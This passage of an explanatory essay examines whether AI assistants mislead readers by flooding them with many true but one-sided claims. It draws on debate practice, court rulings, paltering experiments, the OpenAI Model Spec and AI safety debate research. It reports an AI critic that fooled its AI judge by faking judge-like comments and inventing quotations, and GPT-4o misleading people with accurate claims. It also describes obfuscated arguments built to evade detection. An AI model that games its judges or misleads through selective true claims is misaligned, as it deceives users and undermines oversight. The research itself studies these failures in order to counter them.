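On average, 5% of the claims are wrong in both the long reply and the short one, so a reader who checks three claims in either has a 14% chance of finding an error. But the long reply leaves more claims unchecked. If all three hold up, the chance of an error among the remaining claims is 10% in the short reply and 68% in the long one.

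How much an undetected error matters depends on how the claims fit together. If the claims are 25 separate reasons for a conclusion, losing one usually makes little difference. If they are steps in a chain of reasoning, a single error breaks the argument. At a 5% error rate per step, a chain of five steps is entirely correct 77% of the time, and a chain of 25 only 28% of the time.

Checking even one fact can be useful if the speaker can't predict which one the listener will check. Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) studies a speaker who can lie and a listener who can check only one fact. In one example, a request is justified if at least two of three facts support it. The speaker names two facts that he claims support the request, and the listener tosses a coin to decide which of them to check.

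A speaker with two supporting facts always passes. A speaker with only one has to lie about the other and fails half the time. If all eight combinations are equally likely, the listener makes the wrong decision 19% of the time, compared with 25% under the best rule that doesn't use chance. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) tested games based on this research in the laboratory and found that listeners did better when one of the two parts of a message could be verified.

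Readers can use the same method by checking claims at random instead of checking the easiest ones. But random checks work in the model partly because they discourage lying, and the prospect of a check won't make an assistant more careful if it gets a fact wrong by mistake. The listener in the model also rejects the whole request after finding one false claim. That makes sense when the speaker is lying, but it would be an overreaction to one honest mistake among 25 separate reasons.

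### Claims that share a source

The calculations above and most of the models mostly treat each claim as a separate piece of evidence, but real claims often share a source. Suppose an assistant takes 25 favorable claims from five reports, and each report is so one-sided that knowing one of its claims is enough to predict the rest. The reader then has five pieces of evidence rather than 25. Even if the assistant had picked the reports at random, they would move the odds only to about 7.6 to 1, rather than 25,000 to 1.

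Readers can easily miss this. The trials in Osaka, Lyon, Porto and Graz in our earlier example sound like separate studies, but they could be one study run at four hospitals. If so, a flaw in its design would affect all four results.

Connections between claims can also make them stronger. A suspect's fingerprints in a house prove little if he might have been a guest there, and his statement that he has never been inside proves little by itself. Together, they show that he is probably lying. Scoring the two claims separately and adding up the scores would miss this.

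If all 25 claims depend on one report, and the only risk is a 5% chance that the report is worthless, the chance of any error falls from 72% to 5%. But if the report is worthless, the reader can't rely on any of the claims. The reader can check the whole argument by checking the report, provided the assistant has said that every claim came from it.

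## How have debaters, courts and AI researchers handled too many arguments?

Competitive debaters, lawyers and scientists who argue in public had to deal with too many arguments long before AI assistants existed. Most of their remedies either change what a judge rewards or give an opponent a better way to reply. AI researchers have since borrowed both ideas to help people judge AI systems that know more than the people judging them.

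### When an unanswered argument counts as conceded

"Spreading," a blend of "speed" and "reading," means talking very fast in a competitive debate so that the other side can't answer everything. It began in policy debate, an American school and college format, and dominated the US school circuit by the 1990s. It works because many judges treat an unanswered argument as conceded. This rule helps judges keep their own opinions out of the result, because they don't have to decide whether the argument was any good.

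Suppose an argument takes 20 seconds to make and 40 seconds to answer. If two debaters have eight minutes each, the first can make 24 arguments and the second can answer 12. If both talk twice as fast, the first makes 48 and the second answers 24, so the number left unanswered rises from 12 to 24. If only the first speeds up, 36 go unanswered. Each debater therefore has a reason to talk faster, even though more arguments go unanswered when both do.

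Defenders of spreading say it allows deeper debates than a slow style meant to persuade untrained judges. This is plausible when the debaters and the judge can keep up, as they often can after years of practice. Critics say it excludes people and favors teams that can afford prepared material. Ted Cruz, a US senator and former national debating champion, called spreading "a pernicious disease."

Some judges now tell debaters in advance that they will ignore anything they can't follow, or that a bad argument can lose even if nobody answers it. Organizers have also created slower formats. Public forum debate, introduced in the early 2000s with untrained judges in mind, rewards fewer and deeper arguments. The Big Questions format has required a conversational speed and tone since 2016. But spreading continued where judges still rewarded it, and in 2018 it was still standard at events in Lincoln–Douglas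 debate, a one-on-one format.

Someone who gives in to an assistant because they can't answer its twelfth point is following the debaters' rule that an unanswered point is conceded. Readers aren't bound by that rule and can leave a point unanswered without accepting it.

### Why judges tell lawyers to drop arguments

Courts limit arguments more directly. Many cap the page count of written briefs and allow as little as 15 minutes for oral argument. Lawyers therefore have to choose what to leave out, and in *Jones v. Barnes* (1983) the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a client can overrule that choice.

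A New York jury convicted David Barnes of robbery and assault. Barnes asked his court-appointed appeal lawyer, Michael Melinger, to raise several claims. Melinger rejected most of them, listed seven claims he was considering, and argued three. Barnes raised three more of the seven in his own briefs, but he lost. A federal appeals court later ruled that an appointed lawyer must argue every reasonable point the client asks for, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

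Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the majority that experienced advocates had always stressed dropping weaker arguments and focusing on one central issue, or a few at most. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in 1951 that "Legal contentions, like the currency, depreciate through over-issue." Jackson thought judges readily believe that a lower court made one mistake but grow more doubtful with each further mistake a lawyer alleges, because a long list suggests that the lawyer has little confidence in any one claim. Burger also cited a practice manual that warned against raising more than three or four issues.

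This evidence comes from the experience of judges and lawyers, not experiments. But it fits the finding that weak arguments can put off careful readers, and appeal judges are among the most careful readers.

Justice William Brennan dissented. He called the majority's advice good and said a wise client would want only the two or three best arguments, but he thought the decision should belong to the client, who would be the one going to prison. He pointed out that a lawyer working for a flat fee has a reason to finish quickly, and that clients who already distrust their appointed lawyers will trust them even less if those lawyers can overrule them. He also doubted that weak arguments do much harm, because he believed appeal judges can usually recognize a good claim among bad ones. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the majority about the Constitution but thought lawyers had an ethical duty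 to argue any reasonable claim their client insists on.

Burger and Brennan were both discussing how to win. A lawyer who drops the weak arguments presents a stronger case to the judge than the full list would, and can rely on the opposing lawyer to point out the weaknesses. When an assistant does the same for a reader, there is no opposing lawyer to point them out.

Corporate disclosure law is closer to an assistant's situation, because it is meant to inform people rather than help one side win. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered which facts a company may not leave out when it asks shareholders to vote. A lower court had counted a fact as "material," or important enough, if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. Justice Thurgood Marshall's majority opinion set a stricter test, under which a fact is material only if it very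 probably *would* matter to a reasonable shareholder's vote. Marshall warned that the looser test could lead managers to bury shareholders in an "avalanche of trivial information" to avoid liability, according to the case summary by Lexplug, a legal study site.

Marshall's test sets no fixed number of facts. It might require thirty before one vote and two before another. It also forbids leaving out the most important fact, which a limit on the number of claims would allow. However, the test depends on shareholders later discovering the omission and suing, and someone who never learns what an assistant left out can't complain about it.

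### Answering the technique instead of each claim

A scientist in a public debate can't make the other side drop arguments, but can avoid answering them one by one. *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* describes guidance on this from the World Health Organization's European office. If an opponent says that vaccines should be 100% safe, the scientist can reply with facts about vaccine safety, or can address the *technique* by pointing out that the opponent is demanding something impossible, since no medical product is 100% safe.

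Researchers repeatedly find five techniques in science denial: impossible expectations, fake experts, conspiracy theories, misrepresentation or false logic, and selective use of evidence. Arguments against vaccines tend to fall under five topics, such as safety and effectiveness. Combining the topics with the techniques gives 25 kinds of argument, but a scientist who answers only the technique needs to prepare just five replies.

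Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch, psychologists at the University of Erfurt, published a test of both kinds of reply in 2019. In six online experiments, 1,773 people in Germany and the United States read or heard someone arguing against vaccination or, in one experiment, against action on climate change. An advocate for science then replied with facts, named the speaker's technique, did both, or did not reply.

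Both kinds of reply reduced the damage to people's attitudes, naming the technique by 0.31 standard deviations and giving facts by 0.21. They also reduced the damage to people's intention to get vaccinated or act on climate change, by 0.31 and 0.33 respectively. Doing both was not clearly better than doing either one, so a short reply may be enough. Even with a reply, people in most of the experiments ended up less favorable to the scientific position than they had been at the start.

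The experiments weren't designed to test replies to many claims at once. In the script for the fourth experiment, for example, the opponent keeps returning to a single argument about safety. Naming the technique should save more time against twenty arguments than against one, but it could be less convincing if listeners want to hear the other nineteen answered.

The approach is also harder to use against true claims. The right reply to a one-sided list is "You have picked only the evidence that suits you", but listeners will probably want an example of what is missing, so the person replying has to know one. The approach is also easy to abuse, because someone who doesn't want to deal with a long and sound case can call it a Gish gallop.

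### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed using debate to supervise AI systems that know more than people do. Two equally capable AIs argue for different answers to a question, and a person decides which AI wins. Developers train the AIs to win. The proposal rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so that honesty becomes the best strategy.

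Debate could also let people judge an argument that is too long to read. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a computer program. A second AI says one function in it returns the wrong value. The first defends the function step by step, and the second disputes one of those steps. Eventually they are arguing only about which version of a software library the company uses. A person can look that up and decide who is right without understanding the rest of the program.

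This can save the judge a lot of checking. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong. If the opponent can always say which half of the remaining steps contains the mistake, the judge can find it in ten rounds.

### A mistake that nobody can find

The method fails if the opponent knows that the argument is wrong but not where. An opponent who has to guess in each of those ten rounds has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the mistake.

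In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal mistake that neither side could locate. They called this the **obfuscated arguments problem**.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of smaller numbers that nobody has managed to find. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it has no prime factors picks a suitable number, X, and makes two claims:

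1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater can prove that RSA-2048 has prime factors, so at least one claim must be false. But identifying a false one would take progress on a problem no one has solved. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, because the honest proof is much easier to check. Their physics examples were harder to tell apart from honest arguments.

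A dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the mistake is either. They can start with the answer they have to defend and look for a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. They then defend that claim the same way, and so on. If the answer is wrong, some of the supporting claims will almost certainly be false, but the debater has never had to tell an obvious lie.

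The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. A dishonest debater can also claim that an opponent's long, correct argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is flawed or correct, nearly every step the judge checks turns out to be right. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for mistakes, or robust enough that a few mistakes don't make its conclusion wrong.

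Separate reasons for a conclusion are more robust than a chain of steps, but they can still mislead if they all favor one side. Barnes and Christiano found that some dishonest debaters made only correct claims that were misleading when put together. The rules required the honest debater to dispute one claim, but none of them was wrong.

Their solution was to let debaters also argue about whether the claims, taken together, support the answer. A debater could then accept that NASA lost its original Moon landing tapes, but argue that this is no reason to think the landings were faked.

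### Putting a probability on each step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a way to handle obfuscated arguments that doesn't require the opponent to find the mistake. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick a claim and argue that the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover can't find a bad estimate, the estimator wins.

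To see why this helps, suppose an argument has ten steps, one of which is wrong, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each step a 90% chance of being right. If the prover bets against these estimates by saying that a step is right, it gains 0.1 points when the step is right and loses 0.9 when it is wrong. It will be right nine times out of ten, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator has accurately stated its uncertainty, and ten steps at 90% each are not enough to establish a conclusion that needs all ten.

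The drawback is that some correct arguments lose as well. Suppose an argument needs all of its 100 independent steps to be right. The whole argument has a 90% chance of being right if each step is 99.9% likely to be right, but a 37% chance if each is 99% likely. Few judges could tell 99% from 99.9%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument that depends on this difference unstable, and the prover can lose with it even when it is correct. To win reliably, the prover has to find a more robust argument. For a computer program, this could mean running many tests that together make a convincing case even if one or two are unreliable.

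Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average without much more computing power. Three of the researchers found and fixed a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier version. The proofs are about idealized debaters, so they don't show how well the method would work with real AI systems or human judges.

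### Word limits, extra rounds and quotations

Experiments with real AI systems have run into a simpler problem, that arguments can win because of their length. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve difficult math problems and to criticize its own solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. With no length limit, the criticisms grew longer until they won almost every time, even against correct solutions.

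The researchers fixed this by penalizing criticisms that went over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. With the limit, accuracy peaked at 74.7% when training with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, whereas without one it fell as the model learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that looked as if they came from the judge.

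This is good evidence that limiting length can make an AI judge harder to fool, though human judges may not favor long answers as the AI judge did. But the limit sometimes left the critic too little space to explain a subtle mistake. It also restricted words rather than claims. At 150 words, the critic began using bold text and emphatic language, and it occasionally still dominated.

More rounds of argument don't necessarily help either. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale in three of the pairs, and made no difference in the other two. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further replies added nothing measurable.

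The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge also checked its claims. In the two pairs where debate failed, the judge did much less checking after hearing the critic and summarized the criticism as if it were testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a critic who knows no more than the judge has little to add.

Kenton and colleagues did find that an extra round helped when they made the judge much weaker. In that experiment, the critic also learned to invent quotations from the solution it was criticizing, and the judge often accepted them as real. A word limit can't prevent this, since a false quotation can be very short.

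Software can check quotations, however. In several earlier experiments, judges answered questions about a passage they couldn't read, while the debaters could read and quote it. In some of these, a program marked the quotations that matched the passage exactly. Debate helped in this setting, but as Elasky and colleagues point out, its advantage shrank when judges could read the passage. The debaters may therefore have helped mainly by finding the relevant evidence. An exact match also doesn't show whether a quotation is in context. The creationist in Eugenie Scott's example could have quoted Stephen Jay Gould word for word and still misled the audience.

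### Does AI debate help people?

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject where people already had strong opinions. They asked 68 people, half of whom accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 and half of whom were skeptical, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne particles less well than surgical masks.

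People gave an initial answer, then either watched two copies of GPT-4o argue for opposite answers or talked to a single copy that argued for one answer. That single answer was wrong about half the time. Both formats had three rounds, and people could ask questions. The AIs had sources to cite. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind.

| | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before single adviser | Correct after single adviser |
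|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate was clearly better overall than a single adviser, though its advantage among skeptics could be due to chance. It was especially good at keeping people from giving up right answers. Among people with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates ended with a person switching from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of single-adviser sessions.

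People who judged debates between two AIs had more arguments to consider than people who heard from only one AI, but they judged better. This suggests that the amount of argument is less of a problem than hearing only one side.

However, the single adviser was an unusually bad one. Combining the published results shows that people were right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the right answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. At those rates, people would do better with an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time than with debate. So debate is most useful when people can't tell whether their adviser is reliable, or when it is likely to be wrong.

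A larger experiment from October 2026 gives weaker support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. The researchers told the AIs to keep each turn under 100 words to hold people's attention. They didn't test longer turns, so we can't tell whether the limit helped.

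Among people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the 507 people were split among five versions of the experiment, and the percentages imply that only about 92 read a debate and 80 had a single adviser. With so few people, the nine-point gap between the groups' final scores could be chance. The debate group also started lower, and its final score wasn't clearly better than a coin toss.

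Combining several people's answers looked more promising. When Carro and colleagues gave more weight to confident people's votes, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Among AI judges, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop could be due to chance.

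### What works without an opponent or a judge?

A person alone with an assistant has neither an opponent nor an impartial judge. This rules out some of the remedies and weakens others:

| Remedy | Needs an opponent? | Needs a judge or enforcer? |
|---|---|---|
| Not treating unanswered arguments as conceded | No | No, readers can do this themselves |
| Word or page limits | No | Yes, but a developer could enforce them |
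| Dropping weaker arguments | No | No, the speaker does this |
| Requiring every fact that would matter to the decision | No | Yes, someone has to notice what is missing |
| Naming the technique | Yes, unless readers can spot it themselves | No |
| Checking quotations | No | No, software can do this |
| AI debate | Yes | Yes |

The remedies an assistant can use on its own mostly make an argument shorter or its details more accurate. They do little to reveal what the assistant left out, which an opponent usually has to point out.

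A person could ask a second assistant to criticize the first. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that this would help only if the second assistant was better than the person at spotting mistakes, and if the person checked what it said. It's often easy to find an assistant that is better at spotting mistakes, but checking its criticism is harder, because many people ask an assistant when they can't check the answer themselves.

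In both experiments with human judges, two copies of the same model argued for opposite answers, so the opponent doesn't have to be a different model. A developer could therefore have an assistant make the best case against its own conclusion without waiting for the user to ask.

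## Is it dishonest to flood someone with true claims?

Developers already train assistants to be honest. If flooding someone with true claims is dishonest, that training should discourage it, and a separate rule about quantity may be unnecessary. Otherwise, caps or flags need another justification, such as the reader's limited time.

The argument that it's dishonest has two premises:

1. Honesty forbids deliberately creating false impressions, as well as making false statements.
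2. A large, one-sided set of true claims can create a false impression of the evidence.

If both are right, someone who deliberately creates a false impression this way is being dishonest, even if every claim is true. The conclusion doesn't cover people who mislead by accident, and it doesn't imply that every long or one-sided argument is dishonest.

### Can a true statement be dishonest?

Suppose you ask someone selling a used car whether it has ever had problems. It failed to start twice last year, but the seller tells you it drives smoothly and started last week at −5°F. Both claims are true, and you will probably leave thinking the car is reliable.

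*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) used this example to study paltering. It distinguishes paltering from lying, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, in which the deceiver says nothing to correct a mistaken belief. A palterer actively changes what the other person believes.

A seller who palters, or misleads you with true statements, chooses facts that are likely to lead you to the wrong conclusion. You also have no reason to ask another question if you think the seller has answered you. Both points weaken the defense that you drew the conclusion yourself and could have asked more.

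People seem to find paltering easier to justify than lying. In one experiment, Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people to imagine selling the car, with a $1 bonus if it sold. Telling the truth gave them a 30% chance of a sale. Some could lie instead and raise the chance to 80%, and 55% of them did. Others could palter and raise it to only 60%, yet 71% did.

The people they deceive are less forgiving. In another experiment, 80 students played landowners, each negotiating face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development, which the buyer planned. When the students asked about this, some buyers told the truth and some lied. Others paltered by saying that they had only ever developed residential property. Afterward, the students learned what the buyer had planned.

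| Buyer's answer | Sellers who thought the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept | Honesty rating after learning the truth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

Paltering deceived the sellers almost as well as lying did, and they judged it almost as harshly. The gap between the last two honesty ratings could be due to chance.

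People who palter, or mislead with true statements, rate their own honesty higher than the people they mislead do. When pairs of people negotiated over the same land in an online chat, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7. The sellers, once they knew the truth, rated it at 2.8. A fifth of the buyers told to answer honestly paltered anyway. This is a warning for anyone who writes rules for assistants, because someone told to "be honest" may not think that rules out paltering.

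Paltering seems to be worse when it answers a direct question. In a further experiment, 255 people imagined that they had paltered about a car's engine. They rated their own conduct 2.7 out of 7 if the buyer had asked about the engine and 3.4 if the buyer hadn't. People usually ask an assistant questions, so its selective answers will often be the worse kind of paltering.

One of the researchers, Francesca Gino, later lost her tenure at Harvard after the university found that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' page *Living #49*, where her collaborators report who collected the data for this paper, three of the other four researchers say she helped collect data only for a survey of 184 executives, and the fourth doesn't know. In that survey, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, but that figure is less trustworthy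 than the experiments.

The experiments support the first premise, because they show that people who expect an honest answer feel deceived by a misleading true one. But they tested one or two statements about a single hidden fact, and people judged the statements after learning that the speaker had known the truth. So they provide little evidence about long arguments, or about speakers who mislead people unintentionally.

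### What does a long list imply?

The second premise depends on how a list of true claims can suggest something false. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard explanation in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate by following a set of maxims. These include giving as much information as the conversation needs and no more (the maxim of quantity) and saying only what is relevant (the maxim of relation).

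Listeners use these expectations to work out what a speaker means but doesn't say. In Grice's example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy. The letter says only that the student's English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. Readers will conclude that he is bad at philosophy, because a cooperative teacher who had anything good to say about his philosophy would have said it.

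Suppose a patient asks an assistant whether a newer drug is safer than an older one, and the assistant replies with 25 true findings that favor the newer drug. The patient will expect a cooperative speaker to mention any important evidence on the other side, so the reply implies that there isn't any, without stating it. If ten good trials found the opposite, the patient now has a false belief about the evidence.

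That belief can be false even if the conclusion is true. The newer drug might be slightly safer, but the patient might still end up far too confident and ignore a side effect that should have sent them back to the doctor.

A single claim can also mislead people, as the car seller's answer did, but a longer list more strongly suggests that it is complete. Someone who reads 25 arguments for a drug could reasonably think they have read a survey of the evidence, which they would be unlikely to think after reading one. The length also makes it harder for them to find out that the list is incomplete.

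Grice also noticed that if you ask whether something is true and the other person piles up evidence for it, you may suspect that they are less certain than they claim, or that the matter is controversial. This suspicion could protect readers from a flood of claims. But people who are used to long answers from an assistant, even to simple questions, have little reason to infer anything from another one.

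A one-sided list doesn't always create a false impression. Twenty-five true claims about the harms of smoking will leave a reader with an accurate picture, because the evidence points one way. A speaker can also avoid implying that a list is complete by adding, "These are only the arguments in favor." So the second premise is true of some lists and some readers. We don't know how often it is true of assistants' lists, because the main persuasion experiments measured how much opinions changed, not whether people came away with an accurate view of the evidence.

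### Is it manipulation?

A related objection is that flooding people with claims manipulates them. On one common account, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, as a hidden image in an advertisement is supposed to do.

The obvious reply is that claims are reasons, and giving people reasons is the standard example of respectful influence because it treats them as able to judge for themselves. An assistant that withheld good reasons because the reader might find them too convincing would be patronizing, and withholding them would be another way of controlling what the reader believes.

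This reply is strong when the reader can weigh the reasons. It is much weaker when the reader can only notice how many there are. In Petty and Cacioppo's experiment, for example, nine arguments seem to have swayed students with little at stake much as a confident tone of voice might. So on the bypassing account, the same 25 claims could manipulate a tired patient but not a cardiologist who weighs each one.

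But the bypassing account seems to cover harmless things, such as a friendly manner, and to miss paltering. The person who bought the used car reasoned well from what the seller said. The trouble was that the seller had chosen what to say.

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle argued instead that we manipulate people when we try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards we ourselves accept. On this view, an assistant manipulates a reader if it tries to make the evidence look more one-sided than the assistant believes it is, whether the reader weighs the claims or merely counts them. This account fits paltering better, but it makes manipulation depend on what the speaker intends.

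### When the reader knows it's one-sided

A defense lawyer's one-sided closing speech doesn't deceive the jury, because they know that arguing one side is the lawyer's job. Similarly, someone who asks an assistant for the best case for closing a main street to cars is asking for arguments in favor, so a list of them doesn't imply that there are no arguments against. The assistant could give three arguments or thirty without being dishonest.

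This defense works only while the reader knows which role the assistant is playing, and the role can change during a conversation. Suppose a town councillor asks for help writing a speech in favor of the closure and ten messages later asks, "So should we do it?" The councillor now wants advice, and if the assistant keeps listing points in favor, the councillor may mistake them for its overall assessment of the closure.

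Knowing that someone is an advocate doesn't fully protect people either. The receivers in Farina and colleagues' experiment knew the evidence was selected and still weren't skeptical enough. An advocate can therefore be open about their role and still leave people overconfident. That is a reason to worry about the effects of one-sided arguments, but it doesn't make the advocate dishonest.

### The same 25 claims from two assistants

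The hardest reply to answer is that a speaker may sincerely believe the conclusion and not want to mislead anyone. To test this, suppose two assistants know the same 100 equally important facts about closing a main street, 50 in favor and 50 against. A resident asks each whether the town should close it, and both send the same 25 true claims in favor.

One assistant is cynical. It judges the evidence to be evenly balanced, wants the resident to agree, and chooses the 25 claims to hide the balance. The other is sincere. It has concluded that the closure is a good idea, lists the facts that convinced it, and thinks they give a fair picture. (Whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions as people do is a separate question. Here, the words describe what a system represents as true and what it is trying to achieve.)

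If dishonesty depends on intent, only the cynical assistant is dishonest. If it depends on the effect on the reader, the two are equally bad, because the resident reads the same words and forms the same false impression. If it depends on whether the reader can check the claims, the answer depends only on who is reading. Both assistants would be at fault with a resident who doesn't know the other 50 facts, but not with a traffic engineer who does.

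Intent is the best test of *dishonesty*, because we use that word to judge the speaker. Someone who passes on a false train time in good faith has made a mistake but hasn't lied. But a speaker can sincerely believe a conclusion and still intend to mislead people about the evidence. Suppose the sincere assistant believes a plan is good and leaves out the opposing facts because it fears they would put the resident off. It is trying to make the evidence look more one-sided than it is, which is dishonest in the same way as hiding a car's repairs because you are sure the buyer will love the car. So sincerity is a good defense only if the speaker also thinks the claims represent the evidence fairly.

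But intent is a poor basis for a rule that developers have to enforce. The two assistants produce identical text, so nobody could tell them apart by reading it. An assistant could also pick up a habit of one-sided argument in training without intending to mislead anyone. For example, if people rate confident, well-supported answers more highly, it might learn to leave out whatever makes its answers look less certain.

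The effect on the reader would be easier to measure, but judging an assistant only by that effect would be too strict, because some readers will misunderstand even a careful answer and every answer leaves something out.

We already hold people to a standard between these two. A surgeon who honestly believes in an operation and describes only its benefits hasn't lied, but has failed the patient, because any competent surgeon would know that the patient needs to hear the risks. By this standard, an assistant would be at fault if it should have expected the reader to come away with a seriously wrong picture of the evidence. Both of our assistants would be at fault. The reader's ability to check also matters, since an assistant can expect a traffic engineer to fill in gaps that a resident can't.

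The sincere assistant could have met this standard with one sentence rather than 25 more claims: "There are about as many good arguments against the closure, mostly about deliveries and disabled access, but I find these more convincing." The resident would then know that the list was one-sided and what to ask about next.

### What do developers' own rules require?

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In the version dated October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives its assistant several instructions that bear on flooding:

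- It must never steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints."
- By default, it should not mislead people by "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding."
- On topics with several perspectives, it should present the strongest arguments for each position and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it.
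- It should be succinct, and it should answer a question directly instead of giving a list of facts.

The cynical assistant would break both of the first two rules if the agenda was its own. The sincere assistant would arguably break neither, because one prohibits pursuing an agenda and the other prohibits deliberately withholding information. But the sincere assistant would break the rule on presenting each position, which depends only on what the answer contains. That rule is therefore the main safeguard against one-sided floods of true claims, and an evaluator can apply it without guessing what the model intended.

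It is also a default that users and developers can override. In OpenAI's example, a user writes, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." The approved answer lists points in favor of taxes, with a note that most persuasion is allowed on request. This fits the defense of the known advocate, since the user asked for one side.

Another of the Model Spec's examples is harder to defend. A developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. The approved answer begins with "No" and argues against the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction. It adds that its usage policies prohibit some forms of intentional deception, and that other companies' customizations within ChatGPT must not introduce biases or omissions that could keep users from forming informed opinions. But in another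 company's product built on OpenAI's models, an assistant could apparently follow the Model Spec while the user mistakes its advocacy for neutral information.

None of these rules limits the number of claims. The closest one covers the side effects of the assistant's advice or actions. If the details are extensive, the assistant should summarize the key points first and offer the rest on request, so that the user stays in control "without being overwhelmed." This would work well for arguments too, but OpenAI applies it only to side effects. OpenAI also tells the assistant to leave out inessential details it is unsure of, which would remove some doubtful claims but no well-established ones. And it asks for longer answers on complicated topics, where readers are least able to check the claims.

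OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, had a simpler default: "Don't try to change anyone's mind." An assistant that followed it would have had little reason to pile up claims for a conclusion, though it could still have misled people by answering questions selectively.

The Model Spec has changed since October 2025, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no new rule on agendas, selective emphasis or the number of claims. They describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 that covered teenage users, questions with false premises, and clarity about what the assistant can do, and they also mention minor edits. In May 2026 OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses," but presented this as an improvement in style and quality, not in honesty.

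In announcing the constitution it uses to train Claude, Anthropic lists honesty as part of being "broadly ethical" but doesn't mention the number of claims in an argument. Both companies also warn that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposes a narrower standard that holds AI systems responsible for "negligent falsehoods," meaning false statements that a system should have been able to recognize as false. One advantage is that nobody has to prove what the system believed or intended. But a standard for individual statements doesn't stop a system from misleading people with true ones, as GPT-4o did when researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate claims.

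Evans and colleagues had a partial answer. If an assistant reliably tells the truth, users can ask it whether its last answer was misleading. The cynical assistant would have to admit that it was. The sincere assistant would probably say no and believe it, though that "no" might be a negligent falsehood if the assistant should have known better. Either way, the user has to think to ask, and someone who has just read 25 good reasons may not see the need.

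## Should an assistant cap the number of claims?

A developer who wants to cap claims has to decide what to count, when the limit applies, and what happens to the claims it leaves out. Here are five possible designs, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

- A **fixed cap** allows five claims per reply, whatever the question.
- A **per-conclusion cap** allows three claims for each conclusion that people dispute.
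- A **strongest-first rule** has the assistant give its best few claims and offer the rest.
- A **matching rule** requires one claim for the other side for every claim on the first.
- An **arguing-only cap** allows five claims per reply when the assistant argues for a conclusion, and any number when it informs.

This is what each would do with five requests:

| | Do vaccines cause autism? | Write me an op-ed | List every study on this drug | Which of two drugs should I take? | What are the arguments about raising the retirement age? |
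|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | "No," with five claims | Five claims, however long the op-ed | Five studies | Five claims, perhaps without a key risk | Five claims to share among all sides |
| Per-conclusion cap | Depends on who has to dispute it | Three claims for the op-ed's conclusion | Every study, but three claims for any disputed conclusion | Three claims for the recommendation, if experts disagree | Three claims for each position |
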